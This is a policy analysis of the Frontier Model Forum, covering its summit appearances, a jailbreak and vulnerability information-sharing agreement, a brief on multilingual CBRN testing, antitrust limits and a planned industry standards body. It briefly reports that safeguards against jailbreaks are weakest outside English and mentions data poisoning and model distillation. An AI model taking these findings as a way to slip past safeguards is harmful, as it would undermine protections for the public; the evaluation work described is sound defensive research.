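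The ten speakers were Joslyn Barnhart, Amanda Craig Deckard, Jonas Kgomo, Chris Painter, Yonadav Shavit, Esther Tetruashvily, Chloe Touzet, Christian Troncoso, Shane Witnov and Ashley Zlatinov. At least three have worked for member firms. At a session in New Delhi a year later, Barnhart represented Google DeepMind, Craig Deckard Microsoft and Tetruashvily OpenAI.

Nothing in the summit's official outcome seems to reflect the event. Singh and colleagues describe the Paris statement as focused on sustainability, human rights and inclusivity. The event was also poorly timed, because the text was largely settled by the time the summit opened. Meserole had an earlier opportunity on 11 November 2024, when he was due to speak in France at a round table on companies' voluntary commitments, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Chris Meserole* page. That was early enough to interest the hosts in frameworks,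 but there is no sign that he tried or succeeded.

The UK, at least, wanted more attention to the issues the Forum works on. It refused to sign the Paris statement partly because the statement did not go far enough on AI and national security. Within days it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the US turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singh and colleagues note that such institutes now test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, which are the Forum's main subjects. This made the institutes more natural partners for the Forum than the summit hosts by mid-2025.

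### Five appearances around New Delhi

The Forum was on the programme of at least five events connected with the New Delhi summit:

| Date | Event | The Forum's part |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Meeting of the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, in Chennai | Meserole listed for a panel on an "AI Safety Commons" |
| 18 February 2026 | AI Safety Connect, a side event for about 250 people | Panel on how companies approach safety |
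| 19 February 2026 | Evening side event for industry at a hotel | Panel on secure deployment under differing national rules |
| 20 February 2026 | Session on monitoring AI agents | Closing remarks by Meserole |
| 20 February 2026 | Session on AI standards | Meserole on the panel |

This is more than the Forum managed at any earlier summit, but attending meant much less in New Delhi than at Bletchley, which had a much shorter guest list. Singh and colleagues put the number of visitors to New Delhi at about 600,000, with more than 300 exhibitors. A panel there mostly shows that an organiser wanted Meserole to speak.

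The Chennai meeting was the only one of the five early enough to affect the summit's results. Its programme, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), lists Meserole as a panelist, although it marks the line-up as still to be decided. The working group later proposed a commons, a shared collection of tests, data and tools mainly for the Global South. The Forum can't take much credit for this, because the organisers had already made the idea a theme of the meeting and assigned the keynote on it to Peter Mattson of MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks.

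The two side events of 18 and 19 February were for people who already cared about safety. AI Safety Connect organised the first and co-hosted the second. Its co-founder Cyrus Hodes complained that "The word safety keeps missing from the title" in Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026). The Tribune's *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety* reports that the second event included an official from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services were on the same panel as the Forum, so the Forum's members had access to that official without its help.

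### The panel on monitoring agents

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with academics and civil society groups, hosted the first session on 20 February as part of the official proceedings. Its notice for the session, *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), describes it as drawing on both the Forum's work on safety thresholds and the Partnership's own research. One of the five planned topics was how thresholds could make oversight faster and more credible.

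An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as using software or making a purchase, instead of only answering questions. Agents complicate the Forum's approach because developers apply capability thresholds mainly before release, but an agent can cause harm later, through a long series of steps that each look harmless.

Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026), which includes a transcript, reports that Natasha Crampton of Microsoft argued that testing after release becomes even more important with agents. She wanted continuous monitoring, failures detected as they happen, and clear responsibility for stepping in. Stephanie Ifayemi of the Partnership suggested matching scrutiny to what is at stake, whether the agent's actions can be reversed, and how much autonomy it has. Her proposal resembles a set of thresholds, but it would apply to a particular use of an agent rather than to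 the model behind it.

In his closing remarks, Meserole summarised the session and urged the audience to download the Partnership's new reports. He did not mention any of the Forum's publications or thresholds, although he could have explained how the two kinds of threshold fit together. Two other speakers, Crampton and Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, are directors of the Forum, but they spoke for their companies and said more about agents than Meserole did.

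He was more specific in the session on standards. Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026) reports that he argued best practices for frontier risks should "graduate into actual formal standards". He said standards solve a collective action problem because they keep any one company from gaining or losing an advantage by managing risks differently from the others. Barnhart added that some safeguards against extreme risks are costly. A joint body can make this case better than a single firm, which might seem to be asking for rules that suit its own products. The session also continued the theme of the Paris event, with Barnhart, Craig Deckard and Tetruashvily again among the speakers.

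Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI shared a session on American AI standards with officials from the White House and the US standards centre, but the speaker list in Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* does not include the Forum.

### Two commitments that the Forum did not sign

On 19 February India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* lists the two commitments by title. Under "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage", companies agree to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that governments can see the effects on jobs and productivity. Under "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", they agree to improve how they test models in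 different languages and cultures, especially those that existing tests neglect.

Singh and colleagues count 13 signatories. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names only 11: the six members of the Forum, the Canadian company Cohere, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The Forum itself is not among them. As in Seoul, its members all signed individually.

There is no public evidence that the Forum drafted the commitments or coordinated its members' response. All six members signed, which could be a sign of coordination, but each also had its own reasons to please the government of a very large market. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had little need for an intermediary with that government. Their chief executives posed for a photograph with Prime Minister Narendra Modi after the announcement, according to Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces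 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026).

The Partnership on AI has a better claim than the Forum to credit for the first commitment. Rebecca Finlay, who opened the session on agents for the Partnership, told the audience that it had made "exactly this recommendation" in 2025, when it called on frontier companies to share usage data. This doesn't prove that the Indian government took the idea from the Partnership, but the Forum has no comparable basis for credit and hasn't claimed any. It refers to the commitments in a later brief without mentioning any role in them, although it has been quick to claim credit for frontier AI frameworks.

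The commitments also left out most of what the Forum works on. Hodes welcomed them but said they did not address how companies assess risks before deployment or who holds those companies accountable when something goes wrong. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had urgently discussed national security risks and loss of control "in the corridors", but that the official outcome did not include them.

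### The brief on multilingual testing

On 7 July 2026, less than five months after the summit, the Forum published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief that addresses the second commitment. It is about whether safeguards against the worst kinds of misuse still work when an attacker does not write in English.

There are good reasons to doubt that safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20, and developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English. The Forum's main evidence is a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with government bodies from Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested models on five kinds of harm. Safeguards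 against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, especially outside English. Automated graders also disagreed with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu, so developers who rely on them may miss failures.

In a second Singaporean exercise, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. This shows that models have cultural weaknesses, but bias is a very different problem from biological weapons. The Forum acknowledges that how cultural weaknesses relate to severe risks needs more study. It also says it is unclear whether safeguards fail in other languages because of the model itself or the separate filters around it, and recommends testing the two separately.

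Its other main recommendations are these:

- Write tests in the target language, with people who know both the language and the technical field. Translated tests can miss dangers that have no English equivalent.
- Cover a few high-priority languages fully and others at a basic level, and set a minimum standard for the rest. Tests of jailbreaks should cover more languages, since an attacker can pick whichever one works.
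- Check automated graders separately in each language, and report results by language instead of as one overall score.
- Keep the most sensitive tests private and renew them regularly. Translators and translation services are additional places where dangerous material can leak.
- Measure how much a model helps against what a person could find without it in the same language.

The last recommendation matters most for the Forum's thresholds, which depend on how much a model adds to other resources. Suppose novices succeed at a dangerous task 10% of the time with English websites, but only 4% of the time with websites in another language. If a model raises those rates to 12% and 10%, it looks weaker in the other language but adds six percentage points there and only two in English. A firm that tested only in English would underestimate how much the model helps. In practice the gap would probably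 be smaller, because people can translate English websites.

### Follow-up, or a different problem?

The brief can be read as a follow-up to the New Delhi pledge because the pledge is vague about what companies should test. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) interprets the pledge as calling for safety testing in more languages, which is close to the Forum's reading. DGA, a consultancy, co-hosted the industry evening at which the Forum spoke. Nolan describes the pledge's aim as making models more reliable and accessible outside English-speaking markets, which fits better with Vaishnaw's emphasis on the Global South.

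On that second reading, the Forum has changed whom the pledge is for. The Indian government wanted AI to work well for people who speak neglected languages, while the Forum wants to stop attackers from exploiting those languages. A firm could follow every recommendation in the brief and still sell a chatbot that gives a Telugu-speaking farmer bad advice. The brief does not mention the commitment on usage data.

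The Forum does not present the brief as a way of carrying out the pledge either. It writes that the language gap is "also reflected" in the commitments, citing them as one piece of evidence among several. The research it cites on the gap goes back to 2023, and Larter had argued in New Delhi that benchmarks in different languages matter for safety and security. The Forum might well have written the brief without the summit, though the pledge gave it a convenient occasion.

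This was still a sensible choice for a small organisation that knows about severe risks. Few experts understand both pathogens and Telugu, and it would be wasteful for six firms to recruit them separately and each write their own secret tests. The Forum recommends shared testing infrastructure with restricted access, and sees the national AI institutes as natural partners. So far this is only a proposal, and the brief includes no results from members' own multilingual tests, no deadline and no minimum number of languages.

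### No announced plans for Geneva

The Forum does not seem to have announced any plans for the Geneva summit in June 2027. The Partnership on AI announced its plans in *Building Momentum*, within about a week of the New Delhi summit. It promised to hold regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts, and to track whether governments and companies keep the commitments made at each summit.

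The Forum would be a poor choice for that second job because it would be assessing its own members. It could more usefully propose shared multilingual tests to the Swiss, with money from the firms and support from a few national institutes already secured. Judging by Paris, it would have to do this well before the summit opens.

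## Cooperation between summits: information sharing and the plan for a new standards body

From the start, the Forum's founders wanted to share information about risks. They did not need a summit to do this, but the members took 20 months to agree on how to share it.

### The agreement of March 2025

On 28 March 2025, about six weeks after the Paris summit, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to warn each other about certain dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives three categories of information:

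- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that make a model less safe or secure. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A firm might pass on who the attackers are or what methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

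If Anthropic discovers a way of wording questions that gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the same wording may well work on models from OpenAI and Google. Under the agreement, Anthropic can describe it to them in confidence, and they can fix their own models before it spreads. Such warnings are one of the best arguments for a joint body, because no firm can get them by acting alone.

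Only member firms receive the information. The agreement is voluntary, so a firm that finds a flaw can keep it to itself. Before the agreement, the Forum took the more modest step of making sure that researchers at the other firms heard about several jailbreaks published by Anthropic and OpenAI's published reports on people misusing its models.

The firms may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, including better safeguards, tests and monitoring. Another is developing safer models, for example by generating training data that closes a known safety gap. A firm that uses a competitor's warning to train its model may also improve the model as a product, and only people inside the firm could tell whether it had followed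 the rules.

### What outsiders cannot check

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* on the first year reported that members had "successfully shared" information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which either scientists or attackers might write. In the May brief, the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms.

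Neither document gives any figures or describes any cases, so outsiders don't know how many warnings the firms exchanged, how much each of the six contributed, or how long they took to fix flaws. Three months before the progress update, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described the details of the agreement's implementation and use as "unclear", and most of them still are.

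The firms have a good reason to keep the content of the warnings secret, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings, the number of firms that sent them and the typical time to a fix without revealing any flaws.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) is the best outside evidence that the firms use the channel. Citing people familiar with the matter, it reported in April that the three firms were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. Such copying threatens the firms' profits as well as safety, so it would be more impressive if a firm warned its rivals about an embarrassing flaw in its own model.

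The other weakness is the Forum's limited membership. Just Security points out that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) does not belong, and neither do any startups. If a jailbreak stops working on members' models, an attacker can try it on a model whose developer never received the warning. The Forum announced in February that it would test sharing information with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this. It was also still exploring how to share information with governments, although in 2023 its founders had named governments among the intended participants.

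The Forum has made more progress on shared standards, which it can publish. Its autumn 2026 framework for rating jailbreaks should help firms and outside researchers compare findings and deal with the worst problems first. The Forum is accepting comments on the framework until 21 December 2026.

### What competition law allows

The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. It took this care partly because of competition (antitrust) law, which forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably. ProMarket notes that the US Department of Justice considers exchanging information enough to violate the law, even if the companies never agree on prices.

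Good intentions are not a defence to an antitrust lawsuit, so AI companies could not simply answer one by saying that their agreement made the world safer. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes a case in which engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that competing on price was unsafe. The court called this a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of antitrust law, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

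American courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways. They condemn some, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, which means that they don't ask whether the agreement did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The risk therefore depends on what the firms do together:

- Telling a rival about a jailbreak is probably safe, because it reveals little about prices or plans and leaves each firm free to compete.
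- Testing each other's unreleased models is riskier, because each firm learns what the other is about to sell.
- Agreeing to delay or stop a product is the most dangerous, because it limits what customers can buy.

When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this as a sign that antitrust concerns may hold back work on unreleased models. Lawfare quotes a leading company as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, and treats such a coordinated pause as the most acute form of the antitrust problem.

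A firm can ask the antitrust authorities for an opinion in advance, but according to Just Security the answer often takes months. That is too slow for dealing with a jailbreak, which can spread in hours. The authorities have also withdrawn three older guidance documents, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. These documents set out "safety zones", the conditions under which the authorities were unlikely to object to a collaboration. They were about health care, but companies in other industries had relied on them too. The authorities advised businesses to study the statutes and court decisions themselves.

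Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere risk of antitrust scrutiny can deter even clearly beneficial collaboration. There are several proposals for reducing this risk. After the authorities invited comments on new guidance in February 2026, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for a safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Lawfare suggests copying the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

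The U.S. Senate bill *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) contains an antitrust exemption, and its definition of unauthorised access includes systematic querying to distil a model. This is probably the bipartisan bill that PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists as introduced on 23 July 2026 and sent to the Judiciary Committee. The exemption would give firms a much stronger legal basis for cooperating against distillation.

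Antitrust law can hinder safety work, but it also protects competition. ProMarket raises this concern about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a powerful model so that they could repair their software first. Participants can secure their products before their rivals do, and private contact may lead them to behave alike in the market. The same objection applies to the Forum, where six very large companies exchange warnings that smaller competitors don't get. An antitrust exemption would be easier to defend if it required the firms to pass urgent warnings on to any developer who could act on them.

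Antitrust law can also be a convenient excuse for withholding information. The members found a legal way to exchange jailbreaks once they decided to, and no competition authority stops the Forum from publishing the number of warnings.

### Testimony and comments in Washington

Between summits, the Forum has mostly addressed the US government. The Frontier Model Forum lists these formal comments:

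| Date | Recipient or process | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2024 | NIST | Managing the misuse of dual-use models |
| 3 December 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | Safety of chemical and biological AI models |
| 14 March 2025 | Trump administration's AI Action Plan | National AI policy |
| 12 September 2025 | NIST | Outline of a standard for testing and evaluating AI |
| 9 March 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Security of AI agents |

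The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets technical standards but does not regulate companies. The other two recipients named in the table are the same office within NIST, before and after the Trump administration renamed it. Four of the five comments therefore went to technical specialists who had asked for advice on technical questions, which fits fairly well with the Forum's claim that it doesn't lobby. The comment on the AI Action Plan is harder to reconcile with that claim, because the plan was about what the government should do with AI in general.

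The June 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape*, is harder to classify. Meserole (2026) used much of it to argue factually that the latest models' skill at cyberattacks should not have surprised anyone following the trend. In early 2025, for example, researchers forecast that the best score on a test of software engineering would reach 87% in early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's more powerful Mythos later reached 93%.

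This information is useful to legislators, and Meserole also used it to support his advice to build on existing channels such as the Forum's. Two days before the hearing, President Trump had signed an executive order on early government access to frontier models, so the design of such channels was still undecided.

Meserole declined to advocate particular policies, but Sandra Joyce, the witness from Google, told the subcommittee that AI was too important not to be regulated, according to Hendrix's transcript.

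The Forum's May brief is a better example of an attempt to shape rules. It advises governments on incident reporting, the duty to notify an authority when something has gone badly wrong. The Forum wants narrow definitions of an incident, a say for the companies that would have to report, and deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. It presented the same advice at a NIST workshop on 14 May, where it also said that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

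According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the EU's code of practice must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and include a root-cause analysis. The Forum did not mention the EU, but it warned that deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis will produce unreliable reports. It may well be right, and an authority that receives too many trivial reports could miss an important one. But a company that wanted to limit its obligations would give the same advice, and the Forum's policy against lobbying does not prevent it from offering such advice.

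### How FINRA gets its power

In September 2026, three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were reported to be planning a more ambitious body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the firms hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

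The model for the new standards body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and punishes those that break them. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that bodies of this kind can also expel members.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains why brokers have to obey FINRA's rules. Membership is compulsory, so a broker can't escape the rules by leaving, and the rules have the force of law. A firm that disagrees with a decision can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and then to a federal court. The SEC can also change or delete FINRA's rules. This supervision is a safeguard, but it is also legally required, because under American constitutional doctrine a private body's rules cannot bind others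 without the government's approval.

The planned authority would have none of this. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes three tasks for it: setting standards for testing models before release, setting standards for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has explained what would happen to a firm that ignored the standards.

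| | FINRA | The Forum | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers | Voluntary, six firms | Three firms so far, no announced rules for joining |
| Government supervisor | SEC | None | None |
| Force of its rules | Legally binding | Advice | Not announced |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | One director per member firm | Not announced |

As reported, the plan is closer to the Forum than to FINRA. A company expelled from FINRA can no longer work as a broker, but a developer that left the new authority could still release models. The authority might have some influence if large customers or insurers insisted on certified models. It could also face the antitrust problem, because a standard that keeps a model off the market goes beyond exchanging information. Thomas thinks a full version needs a statute with an antitrust exception. As a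 stopgap, he suggests the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would protect the firms from antitrust liability.

### Why the federal version stalled

The companies first wanted a body under federal supervision, and for a while they had powerful allies. After Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed one on 14 July, it emerged that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a similar plan. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also lists the Republican senator Dave McCormick as a supporter of the idea. However, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) found it still unclear which tests the government's proposed regulator would require and who would pay for it.

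According to Stan, the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Public reports do not show who opposed it. President Trump had little sympathy for the reasoning behind it and had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea. Meta is a member of the Forum, so Trump was hearing opposite advice from companies on the same board.

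There seems to have been no public news of the authority since late September. As of early December 2026, the firms had not announced a launch, a chief executive or any further members.

### The critics of self-regulation

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objected to who would write the rules and whose interests they would protect, not to rules in general. Cohere would compete with the three firms under standards those firms had drafted. Tests that Google could easily afford could be a serious expense for a smaller developer.

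Other critics doubt that firms will be strict with themselves. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, who had welcomed Meta's entry into the Forum two years earlier, has joined the critics. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an earlier article in the same newspaper that made a different objection, attacking FINRA and similar bodies as unaccountable private organisations using powers that belong to government. The newer article still defends the model for AI on the grounds that the technology moves faster than federal rulemaking.

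Thomas accepts that industry could capture such a body. To guard against this, independent governors should outnumber those from industry, and the companies should elect their governors together. If every firm has its own seat, each can push for rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. The Forum's board gives each firm its own seat and has no independent majority. That matters less for a body that only gives advice, but it would be a poor structure for one that judges its own members.

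The critics' case is stronger against the present plan than against the one that stalled, because the stalled plan included a federal supervisor that could overrule a weak standard. Under the present plan, the companies would set the standards, certify the auditors and decide what to do about violations. A private body may still be better than none, especially if it publishes its test results, but it would not necessarily have FINRA's authority just because it copies FINRA's structure.

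### Why not use the Forum?

The three founders already had a joint body for frontier safety, and setting standards was close to its original purpose. They have not publicly explained why they want another.

One possible reason for creating a new body is disagreement among the Forum's members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hold only half of the company seats on the Forum's board, and Meta's chief executive opposes the project. A new body lets the three go ahead without persuading the others. Another possible reason is the Forum's limited funding. Hassabis wanted substantial funding for experts and large-scale testing. Thomas puts the annual pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million, so the Forum's entire revenue in its 2025 financial year would have paid for three.

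The Forum also makes a reasonable argument in its May brief for keeping the two bodies separate. Companies share less if they fear that what they reveal will lead to penalties, so a firm will be more willing to admit a flaw to the Forum if the Forum cannot punish it. On this view, the new authority would police companies, and the Forum would remain a place for confidential warnings.

Even so, the plan does not reflect well on the Forum. The Forum's briefs and reports already cover the new authority's three subjects: testing before release, outside assessment and incident reporting. If the founders had thought this guidance was enough, or that the Forum could grow into a body that enforces it, they would have had little reason to plan a new body. They still see value in acting together, but apparently not through the Forum when they want rules with some force.

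Anthropic and OpenAI have since cooperated on their own. On 5 December 2026 they published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, after telling the US government about weaknesses they had found. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. An AI model that can find such weaknesses has a capability of concern in the Forum's sense, so the firms may also have warned the other members through the Forum's private channel. They issued the public statement without the Forum, and two firms can agree on a text much faster than six.

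## What the firms pursued in their own names

Anthropic and OpenAI issued their cryptography statement without the Forum, which was not unusual. Member firms had dealt with governments in their own names before the Forum existed, and they have continued to do so since.

### Downing Street, May 2023

On 24 May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the prime minister's office, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats, voluntary measures the labs were considering, and international cooperation on safety. Two weeks later, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first AI summit.

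The three executives spoke to Sunak, who would decide on the summit, about its future subject before he had announced it, though this doesn't prove that they gave him the idea. The Forum was founded two months later and could only respond to an existing agenda. Microsoft, the fourth founder, was not at the meeting, so even a very large firm can be left out of an important conversation when officials choose guests individually.

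British government departments regularly publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. Each entry gives little more than the date, the guests and a few words on the purpose. Counting the entries can show how often ministers met an organisation, but not whether they took its advice. An hour with the prime minister may also matter more than a dozen routine meetings with junior ministers.

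### Access to models, one firm at a time

In June 2023 Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. Five months later, the Bletchley statement on testing extended the idea to more companies.

The United States also made separate agreements with the firms. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI on the same day. These would give it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. The memoranda also cover the use of AI in public services, so each company could discuss both safety and future business with the government under one document.

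The Forum could not have offered access itself, but it could have drafted a standard agreement covering when testers get an unreleased model, which safeguards the developer switches off for them, and what they may publish. That would have helped smaller countries in particular, because a company has little reason to negotiate at length with a government that has a small market and few testers. The firms may have preferred to bargain alone, since early access is valuable and they can ask for something in return.

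### Lobbying in Washington

US law requires lobbyists to report who pays them, how much, and which issues they lobby on. According to these filings, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times as much as the year before. Anthropic spent $720,000 and Meta more than $24 million, though much of Meta's lobbying had nothing to do with AI. OpenAI's lobbying spending was nearly as large as the Forum's entire revenue of $2 million in its 2024 financial year.

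The Forum does not appear to have filed as a lobbyist, which fits its policy against lobbying. But the law allows a lot of contact with officials without filing. *Competition and Political Organization* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2011), a study of trade lobbying, quotes the definition: a person counts as a lobbyist for a client only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20% of their work for that client on lobbying over three months. A Forum employee could brief congressional staff every month and stay well below the 20% threshold.

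Lobbying totals for the whole industry also need careful interpretation. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, which covers 2020 to 2025, counts filings as AI lobbying if they mention artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. In 2025, 90% of the lobbyists it counted had mentioned AI itself. The category is still very broad, because it can include a company lobbying for cheaper electricity for its data centres, which is unrelated to the safety of frontier models.

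*Feeling the Elephant*, an analysis of the filings, describes large technology companies as dominating the flow of information to Congress, but it also finds that industry groups such as the Business Software Alliance lobby consistently on AI issues, including copyright, export controls and safety. The Forum's restraint probably disadvantages its members little, since they can also join such groups.

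### Proposals with names on them

The largest policy proposals of 2026 came from individual leaders of member firms. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He wanted outside evaluators to have access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together, and the US to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

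Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the general direction, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House 17 days after the essay appeared. Amodei later wrote that the accord called for steps similar to his proposal for evaluators. He is not a neutral judge of his own influence, and others had already suggested such evaluators. Even so, none of the Forum's ideas has reached a government text as quickly.

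On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a US law with five elements:

- Developers have to assess the risks of their models.
- The models undergo testing and auditing.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
- A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without people keeping up. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.
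- Progress at the frontier is paced, and the government could have the power to block training or releases.

Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a company that complied with the law could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether.

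Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a different plan the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits, adjusted over time, on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing the next limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the labs would agree on the limits among themselves, whereas Amodei's plan depends on Congress.

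OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would presumably be a score that companies may not go below until they have proved their safeguards.

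In a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's article, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed the plan as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a bit harsh, but somebody has to decide when to move limits that "evolve", and companies that want to release a better model would have an interest in moving them.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected the measure to push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. This can make a model much better at solving problems without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company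 could build more dangerous models while staying within the limit.

The Forum was founded to work on technical questions like how to measure capabilities. Two of its founding firms discussed this question on their own websites.

The other founders also spoke for themselves that week. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation", as VandeHei and Allen report. The four founders agreed on a fair amount but did not put it into a joint statement.

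None of this has produced a law yet. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. Some critics wanted more from him. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown in one country would probably not be enough.

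Prominent leaders can also lose favor. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October Washington was losing patience with them and they were becoming a political liability. A little-known association director is less likely to have this problem. Meserole's testimony to Congress in June attracted much less attention than Amodei's essays, but it probably also antagonized fewer people.

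### Leading by example

Amodei also has a theory, which he calls the "Race to the Top", of how one company can influence others without a law or a joint body. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and job candidates choose Anthropic partly for that reason. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

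The evidence for this mechanism is his own account. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of the practice's importance. His main objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, and that its example encourages others to do the same.

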